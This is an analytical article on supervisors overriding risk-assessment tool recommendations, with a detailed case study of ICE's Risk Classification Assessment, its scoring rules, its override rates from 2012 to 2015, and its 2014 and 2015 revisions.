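# Supervisory overrides of algorithmic risk recommendations: the gap between a tool's recommendation and the final decision

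## How a score becomes a decision and how overrides are counted

A risk assessment tool is a checklist or statistical formula that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate the likelihood of a bad outcome, such as a missed court date, a new offence or harm to a child. Courts, police forces, immigration authorities and child-protection services use these tools to help decide whom to detain, release, investigate or protect. Many of the tools also recommend an action. A person still makes the decision and may override the tool, which means choosing something other than what it recommended.

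Agencies adopt these tools largely to treat similar people similarly. An override may undo that consistency or correct an error by the tool, and agency records rarely show clearly which happened.

### From facts to decision

American juvenile detention uses about the simplest version of this process. *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart, 2006), a guide for the Annie E. Casey Foundation's programme to reduce juvenile detention, describes the steps. When police bring in a child, an intake worker uses a checklist to assign points for the alleged offence, earlier arrests and probation status. The points add up to a score, which a decision scale converts into a recommendation. On Virginia's scale, the recommendation is release for 0 to 9 points, an alternative such as home confinement for 10 to 14, and secure detention for 15 or more.

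The score estimates risk, but the recommendation also depends on the cutoff, which is a policy choice about how much risk to accept. Steinhart recalls a local committee whose first draft set the cutoff for detention at 8 points and gave 8 points to every type of felony. Under that draft, the tool would have recommended detention for any child accused of a felony.

Tools for adults can have more stages. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool, uses age and criminal history to produce separate scores for failure to appear in court, new crime and new violent crime. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a fixed formula in Dane County, Wisconsin, that combines the three scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct. The formula produces one recommendation, either cash bail or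 a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. Because local considerations vary, two counties could make opposite recommendations for a person with the same scores.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), which rates flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high and then recommends a custody decision. An officer responds to the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, use "dissent" for an objection that either of them records with a written explanation. An officer's dissent counts as an override only if the supervisor's final decision also departs from the recommendation.

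### Why agencies want the recommendation and also allow the override

The argument for a recommendation is mostly about consistency. Steinhart lists objectivity (the decision rests on ascertainable facts rather than the screener's opinion of the child) and uniformity (every child faces the same criteria). In a reply to the DHS inspector general, published in *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), ICE likewise named consistency and transparency as principal goals of its tool, but it also called some overrides desirable.

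*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, represents the tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant facts that the judge can see and the tool cannot, such as remorse. The last term, ε, is noise, meaning anything that sways the judge without bearing much on the risk, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. An override based on U may well correct the tool, which is why an agency that wants consistency might also want exceptions. But an override caused by ε brings back the arbitrariness that the tool was meant to remove, and a spreadsheet of decisions does not show which kind of override occurred.

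In Steinhart's examples of U, the warrant that brought a child in turns out to be a mistake, or the child has surrendered voluntarily and his parents are there to take him home. The tools in the foundation's programme deliberately do not score a child's danger to himself, partly because nobody can quantify it well and partly because staff had so often used "protection" as a reason to lock up healthy children. A suicidal child with a low score may therefore need an override, though Steinhart would prefer that a hospital or clinic take him.

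Discretion is the authority to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are generally bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm, so their overrides often add inconsistency and bias. To address this, Steinhart keeps discretion but makes it harder to use. The screener must write down a specific reason for each override, and a supervisor must approve it.

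### The override rate and its two directions

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the tool made a definite recommendation. Overrides that are harsher than the recommendation need a different denominator from those that are more lenient, because where the only choices are detention and release, officers can be harsher than the tool only when it recommends release.

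In an invented example, a tool assesses 1,000 people and recommends detention for 900 and release for 100. Officers override 9 of the detention recommendations and 60 of the release recommendations.

| Recommendation | Cases | Officers agree | Officers override | Override rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detain | 900 | 891 | 9 | 1% |
| Release | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 931 | 69 | 6.9% |

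Officers almost always follow the tool when it recommends detention, but they reject its release recommendations more often than they accept them. The overall override rate is still only 6.9% because the tool recommends detention in most cases. The overrides raise detentions from the recommended 900 to 951 (891 as recommended and 60 by override) and reduce releases from 100 to 49.

The overall rate is the average of the two directional rates, weighted by the share of each recommendation (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%). If the tool had recommended detention for 500 people and release for 500, the same directional rates would have produced an overall rate of 30.5%. So a change in the overall rate between years, or a difference between two offices, may be due only to a different mix of recommendations.

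Steinhart insists on the directional rate for this reason. He warns that dividing the "detain overrides" by all scored children gives a falsely low figure, which in the example would be 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The proper denominator is the children whose scores qualify them for release, which puts the invented agency's rate at 60%. The foundation's advisers suggested a ceiling of 15 to 20% for this rate, and Steinhart treats anything above 25% as a sign that the screening system needs immediate repair.

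Overrides can also be more lenient than the tool, as most were in the Dane County cases where the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts imply that the judge rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail (162 of 335) and 11% of those for a signature bond (70 of 613).

### Referrals and other problems with the denominator

In certain cases, some tools issue a referral, which makes no recommendation and leaves the choice to a supervisor. Suppose the invented agency has 200 referrals on top of its 1,000 cases, and supervisors detain 180 of the people referred.

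One mistake is to count the referrals as agreement, which lowers the override rate to 69 out of 1,200, or about 5.8%, even though those cases had no recommendation to follow. ICE's tool provides a real example. DHS OIG counted 49,861 overrides in 228,095 decisions, or 21.9%, but 41,971 of those decisions came without a recommendation. Excluding them raises the rate to 26.8%.

Leaving the referrals out gives the correct override rate, 6.9%, but it also omits 200 decisions, 180 of them detentions. The tool's recommendation prevailed in 931 of all 1,200 cases, or 78%, rather than the 93% that the override rate alone might suggest. An agency could also lower its override rate without changing any decisions. If its tool referred the 100 people whom it used to recommend for release, the 60 harsher overrides would no longer be counted and the rate would fall to 1%. Reports of the override rate therefore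 also need to include the share of referrals and what supervisors did with them.

Mandatory detention, which the agency treats as required by statute whatever the person's risk, causes a similar problem. If 400 of the 900 detention recommendations fell under such a rule, officers had a real choice in only 500, and their 9 lenient overrides amount to 1.8% of those. The agency must also decide what counts as detention. Steinhart found that some juvenile facilities allowed a grace period before they recorded a child as detained. If that period is long enough, a child whom the tool recommended for release can spend the night in a cell without anyone recording an override.

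### Agreement and deference

A low override rate may suggest that officials are rubber-stamping the tool's recommendations. Following a tool's output when the available evidence should have led the person to reject it is usually called automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

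Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting a tool's output even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Neither term means the same thing as a low or high override rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a child-protection worker may trust a risk score and still depart from it because the family has just been investigated. Such an override is an exercise of discretion and need not involve aversion to the tool.

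Nor does agreement prove automation bias, since the official may have reached the same view alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this point into their definition. They measure reliance as the probability that a person's final choice matches the tool's recommendation, given that the person's own prior view was different:

reliance = Pr(final choice = tool's recommendation | own view ≠ tool's recommendation)

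The quantity is undefined when the person and the tool already agree. Experimenters also separate these cases from disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports an "agreement fraction" for all cases and a "switch fraction" for only those that began with a disagreement.

Two offices could each override 9 of the 900 detention recommendations, a rate of 1%, and still differ in how much they rely on the tool. In the first office, officers working without the tool would have released the same 9 people and detained everyone else. The tool changed none of their decisions, so their reliance is zero. In the second, officers working without the tool would have released 300 people, but after seeing the recommendations they released only 9 of them. The tool changed 291 of those 300 decisions, so their reliance is 97%.

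Even the second office may not be showing automation bias. If the tool predicts better than the officers do, deferring to it could be the right policy, and doing so would be automation bias only if the officers had evidence in front of them that the recommendation was wrong. Guo and colleagues add that a person can rely on a tool the right amount overall and still lose accuracy by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Steinhart's ceilings can limit the number of overrides without ensuring that officials override the right recommendations.

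Override rates also matter outside government. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on how companies use AI, reports that organisational researchers now treat the override rate and the accuracy of overrides as core indicators of well-calibrated trust. Accuracy is the more informative measure, but an agency's files rarely contain it.

To tell deference from agreement, a researcher needs some evidence of what officials would have decided without the tool. The most direct evidence is a set of decisions made without it. In the Dane County trial, chance determined whether the judge received the PSA's recommendation. The decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not receive it and in 75.5% when the judge did. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the 75.5% match rate alone does not show how often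 the judge followed the tool. Because the increase is a net figure, the recommendation may have moved the judge towards it in somewhat more cases and away from it in a few. Some of the agreement may also come from judges who ignore the tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) points out that judges can do this, and their decisions will still often match the recommendation.

Researchers can also ask people for their own view before showing them the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on computer-aided pathology, describes a strict test of this kind, which counts the correct first judgements that people reverse after wrong advice. The test works because the pathologist's question already has a right answer, unlike the question of whether a defendant will return to court.

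Mistaken scores offer another way to tell whether staff follow a tool's recommendations. When a tool displays one, as happened in the child-protection office that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, staff who defer to the tool will follow the score, while staff who weigh the case themselves will depart from it more often than usual. A sudden change in the recommendations can also show their influence. The people who come before an agency seldom change much from one week to the next, so if decisions jump when the recommendations do, the recommendations are the likely cause. Hausman used a change of this kind at ICE in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*.

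### Selective labels

Checking what happened afterwards cannot settle whether overrides are wise, because misconduct after release can be observed only among people who were released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the invented example, the agency can find out whether the 9 people whom officers released against the recommendation came back to court. It cannot find out whether the 60 whom officers detained against the recommendation would have come back. Even if all 60 would have appeared at every hearing, the agency's files would not show that detaining them was a mistake.

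The outcomes of the 40 people whom officers released as recommended may not show how the 60 they detained would have behaved. If 4 of the 40 absconded, the same rate would give 6 of the 60. But if officers had a good reason for detaining those 60 (something in U), the 60 were riskier than the 40 despite having the same scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a better method for courts that assign cases to judges at random. Some judges are more lenient than others, so the behaviour of the people they release gives an idea of how similar people detained by strict judges would have behaved. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead ran a trial that randomised who saw the recommendation. This lets them estimate the difference in error rates between a judge with the tool and a judge without it, although neither error rate is itself observable.

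Both methods evaluate a decision as a prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that this fits bail better than sentencing, where a judge may also weigh retribution and deterrence. For example, a judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence because the crime was serious has overridden a risk tool without misjudging the risk.

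## What ICE's tool recommended and what supervisors decided, 2012 to 2014

Before ICE had a risk tool, the number of people in US immigration detention on a given day grew from about 20,000 in 2001 to 32,100 in 2009, according to Koulish and Evans (2021) in *Punishing with Impunity*. In 2009 Dora Schriro, who had run Arizona's prisons, investigated the detention system for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department.

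Schriro reported that ICE was holding people in facilities designed for criminal prisoners, at greater cost and under harsher conditions than most of them required. ICE also had no standard method for judging who was likely to flee or hurt someone. She recommended a risk tool, which she expected to identify high-risk people more reliably and reduce detention overall. She also wanted ICE to use alternatives such as electronic monitoring more often.

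### Mandatory and discretionary custody

Immigration detention is civil, so the government may not use it as punishment. The Supreme Court accepts two reasons for it: ensuring that people appear for their hearings or removal, and protecting the public from danger. The tool's ratings for flight risk and public safety match these reasons.

Congress requires ICE to detain some groups of people, with a few exceptions, mainly for asylum seekers. This mandatory detention covers people with certain criminal convictions, from serious violence to drug possession, and people in expedited removal, a procedure that lets an immigration officer deport a recent arrival without a hearing. It also covers people who came back after an earlier deportation and anyone in the first 90 days after a final removal order.

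In the remaining cases, ICE has discretion to hold the person, set a bond of at least $1,500, or release the person under supervision. Its regulations require it to judge danger and flight risk case by case.

If a supervisor allows bond, the detained person can pay it and leave. Otherwise, in discretionary cases, the person must ask an immigration judge for a hearing, which can take weeks to arrange. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that judges have refused bond in about 54% of such hearings since 2001. The supervisor's decision on bond can therefore matter almost as much as the decision on detention.

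### How the tool reached a recommendation

ICE began testing the RCA in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had it running nationwide by the end of January 2013. It kept the scoring rules secret until Evans and Koulish obtained them through a lawsuit. ICE used the first set of rules, described here, until January 2014.

An ICE officer completed the assessment while booking a person into custody. The software filled in much of it from immigration and criminal databases, but the officer might still have to ask up to 178 questions (Koulish, 2016, *Using Risk to Assess the Legal Violence of Mandatory Detention*). The officer first looked for "special vulnerabilities", such as serious illness, pregnancy, sole care of a child, or a history of torture. The software then checked whether the person was subject to mandatory detention.

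The tool then calculated a public-safety score. The charge or conviction that had brought the person to ICE's attention added 2 to 7 points depending on its severity, and older convictions, open warrants and suspected gang membership could add more. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence added 7 points even without a conviction. Robbery added 6. A total of 0 to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high, so a single drunk-driving arrest was enough for a medium rating.

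The flight-risk score added points for signs that a person might abscond and subtracted points for ties to the community. A final removal order with no appeal pending added 5. An American spouse or child subtracted 2, while living with close family, six months at the same address, a work permit and a lawyer each subtracted 1. A low rating required a score of −5 or lower. A man who had lived for years at one address with his American wife would get −4 for being married to an American, living with close family and staying at the same address. That was medium risk, so he would need a lawyer or another deduction to be rated low.

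The two ratings together produced one of four recommendations: release, detain with eligibility for bond, detain without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which is a referral. In ordinary discretionary cases, ICE used this matrix:

| Flight risk | Low public-safety risk (0 to 4) | Medium public-safety risk (5 to 11) | High public-safety risk (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−5 or lower) | Release | Referral | Detain, eligible for bond |
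| Medium (−4 to 1) | Referral | Referral | Detain, eligible for bond |
| High (2 or more) | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

The tool recommended release for only one of the nine combinations of ratings. It recommended detention whenever either rating was high. It calculated the bond by adding the two scores and multiplying the sum by $1,000, so a public-safety score of 12 and a flight score of −4 gave $8,000.

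Three groups had different rules. For people under mandatory detention, the tool recommended detention without bond whatever their scores, although at first it did not classify expedited removal as mandatory. For people who had never left the country after a removal order, ICE used the same matrix but replaced "eligible for bond" with "without bond". For vulnerable people in discretionary custody, the tool recommended release if both risks were low and made a referral otherwise.

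Evans and Koulish asked ICE for the data behind its choice of factors and weights but received none. They also found no sign that ICE had checked the ratings against what people did after release. The labels "low", "medium" and "high" therefore reflect ICE's judgement about which facts matter, and nobody outside the agency can tell how well they predict flight or crime.

### The officer's response and the supervisor's decision

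Supervisors received the officer's response and any comments, and decided from a summary screen that showed the two ratings, any vulnerability, the result of the mandatory-detention check and the recommendation. They could open the individual factors but did not have to, and they never met the person being assessed.

Supervisors had to justify an override in writing, but not a decision on a referral. ICE acknowledged that the tool left out several factors supervisors should weigh, including how long someone had lived in the country lawfully, whether they had arrived as a child, and whether deportation was likely to succeed. These are examples of U, the relevant facts missing from the tool. People in custody, their lawyers and immigration judges did not see the assessments, so they could not point out mistakes in them.

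### Baltimore in the spring of 2013

In *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, Koulish analysed 592 assessments, reportedly all that ICE's Baltimore office made between 1 March and 17 June 2013. The tool recommended detention, with or without bond, in 77.2% of cases, and supervisors ordered it in 81.1%. The tool recommended release for five people (0.8%) and referred 20.9% of cases to a supervisor. Supervisors detained 57.1% of the people referred, excluding a few who were subject to mandatory detention.

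The figures imply that supervisors released roughly 50 people whom the tool had recommended detaining. Supervisors released 107 people in total, and the tool had recommended release for only five. If supervisors detained 57.1% of the 124 referrals, they released about 53 of those people, which leaves roughly 50 releases that went against a recommendation to detain. The first two percentages don't reveal these overrides, and on their own suggest that supervisors mostly followed the tool and detained slightly more people.

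Koulish's own breakdown, which covers 585 of the cases, confirms this:

| Recommendation | Cases | Supervisor detained without bond | Supervisor detained, eligible for bond | Supervisor released |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detain without bond | 346 | 311 | 1 | 34 |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 110 | 42 | 48 | 20 |
| Release | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Referral | 124 | 50 | 23 | 51 |
| All | 585 | 407 | 72 | 106 |

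The tool recommended detaining 456 people, and supervisors detained 479. They released 54 of the 456, but they also detained 73 of the people referred and four of the five whom the tool recommended releasing. The 106 people released were those 54, 51 of the people referred, and one whom the tool recommended releasing.

The tool made a definite recommendation in 461 cases, and supervisors overrode 101 of those (21.9%). Their decision was more lenient than the recommendation in 55 cases, nearly always because they released the person, and harsher in 46. In 42 of those 46, they denied bond to someone the tool had marked as eligible for it.

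Koulish writes that Baltimore's supervisors overrode the tool's recommendations to detain "relatively infrequently". They did so in 54 of 456 cases (12%), but 242 of those cases fell under mandatory detention, where supervisors had little or no choice. In the other 214 cases, they released 47 people (22%).

### The gap in detention without bond

The DHS inspector general's national figures, which Koulish quotes beside his own, cover 30 July 2012 to 31 December 2013. ICE detained 91.4% of the people it assessed, and it held 78.1% without bond, if that percentage is also of everyone assessed. The tool recommended release for 1,558 people, which Koulish gives as 0.6%, though the exact figure is closer to 0.7%.

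| Outcome | Baltimore: recommended | Baltimore: decided | National: recommended | National: decided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detain without bond | 59.1% | 69.6% | 52% | 78.1% |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 18.8% | 12.3% | 28% | 13.3% |
| Referral | 21.2% | – | 18.4% | – |
| Release | 0.9% | 18.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

Detention without bond was more common among decisions than among recommendations, by about 10 percentage points in Baltimore and 26 nationally.

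In Baltimore, the tool recommended holding 346 people without bond, and supervisors held 407, an increase of 61. Supervisors detained 50 of the referred people without bond. They also took bond away from 42 people and made it available to one, which added a net 41. They released 34 people whom the tool had recommended holding without bond and held four whom it had recommended releasing, which lowered the total by 30. Referrals therefore accounted for most of the increase, and overrides added a net 11 people.

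The national increase had a different source. Supervisors ordered detention without bond for 41.9% of the people referred to them, which accounts for about 8 of the 26 percentage points, so overrides must account for the other 18. The tool rarely recommended release, so nearly everyone detained through an override must have come from the 28% it had marked as eligible for bond. Supervisors must therefore have denied bond to about 60% or more of that group, compared with 38% in Baltimore.

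An ICE briefing from February 2013, which Evans and Koulish obtained, helps explain why. At that point the tool was recommending detention without bond for 47% of people, and supervisors were ordering it for 76%. The override rate was 25%, and the most common cause was expedited removal. The tool was marking people in that procedure as eligible for bond although the law required ICE to detain them, and supervisors were correcting the mistake. ICE had fixed it in the tool by August 2013.

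Drunk driving was the second most common reason for overrides. In roughly 30% of cases with a drunk-driving charge or conviction, supervisors changed "eligible for bond" to "without bond", often because of a local rule. Some field offices automatically detained anyone with such a record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had told its staff that the tool "does not replace local bond guidance and discretion". Two people with the same scores could therefore get different decisions in different cities, an inconsistency the tool was supposed to end.

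The briefing, as Evans and Koulish report it, ranked these causes but did not give the number of overrides each produced. In Baltimore, 16 of the 42 people who lost their eligibility for bond were subject to mandatory detention. The other 26 were discretionary cases, so correcting the tool's legal mistakes cannot explain most of the lost bonds there. It probably explains a larger share nationally, because offices near the border handle many more expedited removals.

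### Why detention rates were so high

Koulish offers three explanations: the law required detention in many cases, the tool rated few people as low risk, and supervisors preferred to detain. He ranks the law first. In Baltimore, 248 of the 592 people (42%) fell under mandatory detention when ICE assessed them, and supervisors released only seven of them. Some of the 248 would probably have had a chance of release under the tool's ordinary rules. One was a 25-year-old Guatemalan man who lived with his family and had a burglary conviction with a sentence of less than a year. The tool rated him as medium risk on both scales, which would have led to a referral if the law had not required his detention.

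Mandatory detention accounted for about half of the detentions in Baltimore, 241 out of 480. But supervisors detained about 70% of the people in discretionary custody. Evans and Koulish also found that ICE had programmed the tool to treat violation of a protection order as a ground for mandatory detention, although Congress had not listed it as one.

The tool's strictness explains much of the rest. Among 339 discretionary cases in Baltimore, it rated 140 people as low risk to public safety but only 12 as low flight risk, and only five as both. The largest group, 92 people, was rated high flight risk and low public-safety risk, and the matrix recommended detention for that combination. ICE's stated priority was to detain dangerous people and to use electronic monitoring and other supervision for those likely to flee, so the recommendation for this group conflicted with that policy.

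The recommendations' effect on supervisors' decisions is harder to determine. Among people in discretionary custody, supervisors detained 78% of those the tool recommended detaining and 57% of those it referred. But the tool was designed to refer lower-risk or vulnerable people, so supervisors might have detained them less often even without it.

Among people with high flight risk, all of whom the matrix marked for detention, the public-safety rating made almost no difference. Supervisors detained 78% of those with low public-safety risk, 75% of those with medium and 79% of those with high. Among people with medium flight risk, they detained 63%, 52% and 68%, respectively. The only clear rise is in this second group, between medium and high public-safety risk, where the matrix's recommendation changes from referral to detention. This suggests that supervisors responded more to the recommendation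 than to the risk behind it, but the evidence is weak because only 28 people had medium flight risk and high public-safety risk.

Supervisors' overrides lowered the detention rate. If supervisors had followed every definite recommendation and made the same decisions on the referrals, Baltimore would have detained 529 of the 585 people, or 90%, instead of the actual 82%. The same calculation for the whole country gives 94%, compared with the actual 91.4%. Supervisors were, however, stricter than the tool's recommendations on whether to allow bond.

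Supervisors' preferences are clearer in referrals, where the tool left the choice to them. Nationally, they detained 70.5% of the people referred, compared with 57.1% in Baltimore. Being vulnerable helped people avoid detention less than ICE had promised. In the early national figures that Evans and Koulish report, supervisors detained 63% of vulnerable people whom the law allowed them to release. The inspector general also found that field offices might have detained a larger share of people when beds were plentiful. Congress required ICE to maintain about 34,000 detention beds.

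Even if supervisors had released every person referred to them, ICE would have detained 69% of the people assessed in Baltimore and about 78% nationally. Most of the detention came from the statutes and from a matrix that almost never recommended release.

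## How ICE changed the tool to match its officers

ICE kept its original scoring rules for about a year after the national rollout. It changed them in January 2014, mainly so that supervisors would override the tool less often, and again in February 2015 to fit the Obama administration's new deportation priorities.

### How ICE judged the tool

In February 2015 the DHS inspector general urged ICE to measure how accurate and useful the tool was. ICE replied that it already did. According to the inspector general's summary of the reply, ICE tracked how often field offices completed the assessment, how often the tool made each recommendation, how often supervisors made each decision, and the override rate. ICE had also compared recommendations with decisions for every crime category and flight-risk factor, and used the results to estimate the effects of various scoring changes.

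None of these measures covers what happened after the supervisor's decision. The inspector general had listed later events that ICE could have counted, such as how many people absconded after the tool recommended releasing them, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had refused to release. ICE objected that it had never meant the tool to predict judges' rulings or who could afford a bond. That objection is fair on those two points, but it doesn't apply to absconding, which the flight-risk score is meant to assess.

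ICE recorded absconding and arrests for its electronic monitoring programme but had no such figures for the risk tool. Of the 17,524 people who left the programme in the 2012 contract year, ICE recorded that 851 (4.9%) had absconded and that other agencies had arrested 705 (4.0%). The inspector general considered these figures incomplete because ICE was taking many people off monitoring before their cases ended and didn't follow them afterwards.

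Judging the tool by its override rate is circular. ICE adopted the tool because Schriro had found that its staff had no standard way of deciding whom to detain. If the tool's accuracy is then measured against the same staff's decisions, it counts as wrong only when it disagrees with them. A tool that always matched supervisors' decisions would have an override rate of zero but would not change any of those decisions. The inspector general similarly complained that ICE was testing whether recommendations "match the decisions officers would already make".

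Overrides can still expose a fault in the tool, as they did when it marked people in expedited removal as eligible for bond, contrary to the law. But the override rate doesn't show whether officers are correcting such a fault or following a local habit, such as refusing bond to every drunk driver. ICE responded to both in much the same way. For drunk driving, Evans and Koulish report, ICE planned to check the tool's scoring and change it if necessary, but it did not plan to make field offices follow the tool.

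### The edits of January 2014

Evans and Koulish reconstructed the changes from more than 1,700 pages of ICE documents. The department at first told them it had no records of the scoring rules, but their lawsuit led to a settlement, signed the day before Donald Trump took office in January 2017. The released files, which Evans and Koulish have put online, include a spreadsheet showing how the scores and cutoffs changed over time. It lists 19 versions of the tool, many nearly identical.

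The settlement required the government to certify that it had handed over everything on certain subjects, but the subjects Evans and Koulish list do not include tests of the tool's accuracy. The absence of such tests from the files therefore doesn't quite prove that ICE never ran any. But the inspector general, who had access to ICE's database and staff, didn't find any either.

ICE told field offices in a memo that the new scores would "strengthen alignment both with ICE priorities and with the actual Detain/Release decisions" of its staff, and that supervisors would need to override the tool less often. ICE also promised to put more emphasis on criminal records.

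ICE changed the tool partly by lowering the cutoffs for public-safety risk. A medium rating began at 4 points instead of 5, and a high rating at 9 instead of 12. ICE also moved some offences up a level. Possession of drugs other than marijuana went from 2 points to 4, which was enough for a medium rating. It moved other offences down, including petty theft and illegal re-entry, and reduced suspected gang membership from 7 points to 5.

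The lower cutoffs mattered a good deal for drunk driving, the second most common reason for overrides. A drunk-driving charge (7 points) and a recent conviction for an ordinary traffic offence (2 points) total 9, which the tool had rated as medium and now rated as high.

Evans and Koulish doubt that the 7 points for drunk driving ever reflected danger. The software also recommended how securely to hold each detained person, and there it dropped the 7 points and scored the offence by its ordinary severity, which was low. They conclude that ICE gave the offence extra weight because it wanted to detain these people. The difference could also reflect the fact that drunk drivers endanger people on the road but not in detention. ICE never produced evidence for the figure of 7, so neither explanation has much support.

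The edits to the flight-risk score mostly helped people with settled lives. Living with close family, staying at one address for six months and owning property each now took 3 points off the score instead of 1. ICE also loosened the cutoffs, so a low rating required a score of −2 or lower instead of −5 or lower. But past absconding now added 2 points instead of 1.

Finally, ICE changed what the tool recommended for several combinations of ratings. The tool had referred people with low public-safety risk and medium flight risk to a supervisor, but now recommended releasing them. For people with low public-safety risk and high flight risk, the recommendation changed from detention with bond to referral to a supervisor. For people with high public-safety risk and medium or high flight risk, it changed from detention with bond to detention without bond, even though the law still allowed ICE to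 offer them bond.

### The edits of February 2015

In November 2014 President Obama announced new priorities for deportation. ICE was to concentrate on people with serious criminal records, people who had entered the country since the start of 2014, and people with recent removal orders. Three months later ICE rebuilt the flight-risk score around the same categories.

Entering without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and visa abuse added 7. A score of 9 or more meant high flight risk. ICE deleted most of the other factors. Having a lawyer, a work permit or a pending application no longer lowered the score, and a history of absconding no longer raised it. The remaining deductions totalled only six points, so a recent arrival needed all of them, including the deduction for military service, to be rated medium.

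A deportation priority determines whom to remove first and need not reflect who is likely to flee. Recent arrivals may have fewer community ties, which could make some of them more likely to flee, but the old score had measured those ties directly. Evans and Koulish argue that detaining people on the basis of deportation priority is unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court accepts immigration detention only as a response to flight risk or danger. They call this part of their argument preliminary.

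The public-safety score changed less. ICE stopped counting ordinary traffic offences, which helped people in states that refuse driving licences to undocumented residents. It raised suspected gang membership to 9 points, enough for a high rating even without a crime. It also gave weapons offences and drug dealing the same 7 points as drunk driving.

ICE also stopped recommending bond. These are the recommendations for ordinary discretionary cases in the two later versions:

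| Public-safety risk | Flight risk | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Release | Referral |
| Low | High | Referral | Referral |
| Medium | Low | Referral | Referral |
| Medium | Medium | Referral | Detain without bond |
| Medium | High | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain without bond |
| High | Low | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain without bond |
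| High | Medium | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
| High | High | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

The number of combinations that led to detention without bond rose from two to five. In 2013, supervisors had to justify in writing any refusal of bond to someone the tool had marked as eligible. Under the 2015 rules, they could still offer bond against a recommendation to detain, but they had to justify the offer instead.

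Bond recommendations may not have stayed out of the tool. After ICE removed the release recommendation in 2017, a spokesman told Vice that the tool "can still make recommendations on bond eligibility". The scoring documents that Evans and Koulish obtained stop before then, so ICE may have restored the option in a later version, or the spokesman may have been wrong.

### One man under three versions

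Police have charged a hypothetical man with possessing cocaine. No court has convicted him, so the law does not require ICE to detain him. He has a lawyer and owns the house where he has lived for years with his wife and their American-born daughter. ICE believes he abused the visitor's visa he came on.

| | Original version | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-safety score | 2 (low) | 4 (medium) | 4 (medium) |
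| Flight-risk score | −6 (low) | −13 (low) | 3 (medium) |
| Recommendation | Release | Referral | Detain without bond |

Under the original rules, his house, his address, living with his family and having a lawyer each take 1 point off his flight score, and his daughter takes off 2. In 2014 the lawyer still takes off 1 point and each of the other factors takes off 3, so his flight score improves by 7 points. But the drug charge now makes him a medium risk to public safety, which rules out a recommendation of release. In 2015 the visa adds 7 points, the lawyer counts for nothing, and his home and family take off only 4.

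Suppose his supervisor would detain him without bond whatever the tool recommended. Under the original version, that decision is an override, and the supervisor has to explain it. Under the 2014 version, it is an ordinary decision on a referral and needs no explanation. Under the 2015 version, it counts as agreement with the tool. The override rate falls, although the man is detained under all three versions.

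Other people benefited from the edits. For a woman with no criminal record and a medium flight risk, the tool's recommendation would have changed from referral to release in 2014, provided her flight risk stayed medium or dropped to low. A man with a low flight risk and two recent traffic offences would have lost his release recommendation in 2014, when ICE began treating his 4 points as a medium risk. He could have regained it in 2015, when ICE stopped counting the offences.

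### Why the override rate fell

ICE told the inspector general that its changes had cut the override rate from 21.9% to 7.6% between January and August 2014. Both rates include cases referred to supervisors without a recommendation in the denominator. Without those referrals, the rate fell from 26.8% to about 9%. Referrals also fell, from 18.4% of cases to 15.7%, so ICE did not lower the override rate by referring more cases.

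The inspector general's breakdown of the earlier period suggests how ICE brought the tool closer to its officers' decisions. Of the 49,861 overrides up to the end of 2013, 42,957 (86%) denied bond to someone the tool had marked as eligible. Supervisors did this to about two-thirds of the people in that group. Another 6,385 overrides (13%) were more lenient than the recommendation.

If ICE had left those decisions alone and only changed the recommendation for the whole group of 64,892 people from "eligible for bond" to "without bond", the 42,957 overrides would have become agreements, and the 17,933 decisions to allow bond would have become overrides. Total overrides would have fallen to 24,837, or 10.9% of all decisions, which is half the actual rate. Nobody would have been treated differently. ICE could have lowered the rate further by changing the recommendation only for the kinds of case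 in which supervisors nearly always refused bond. Its comparison of decisions across every crime category was well suited to finding those cases.

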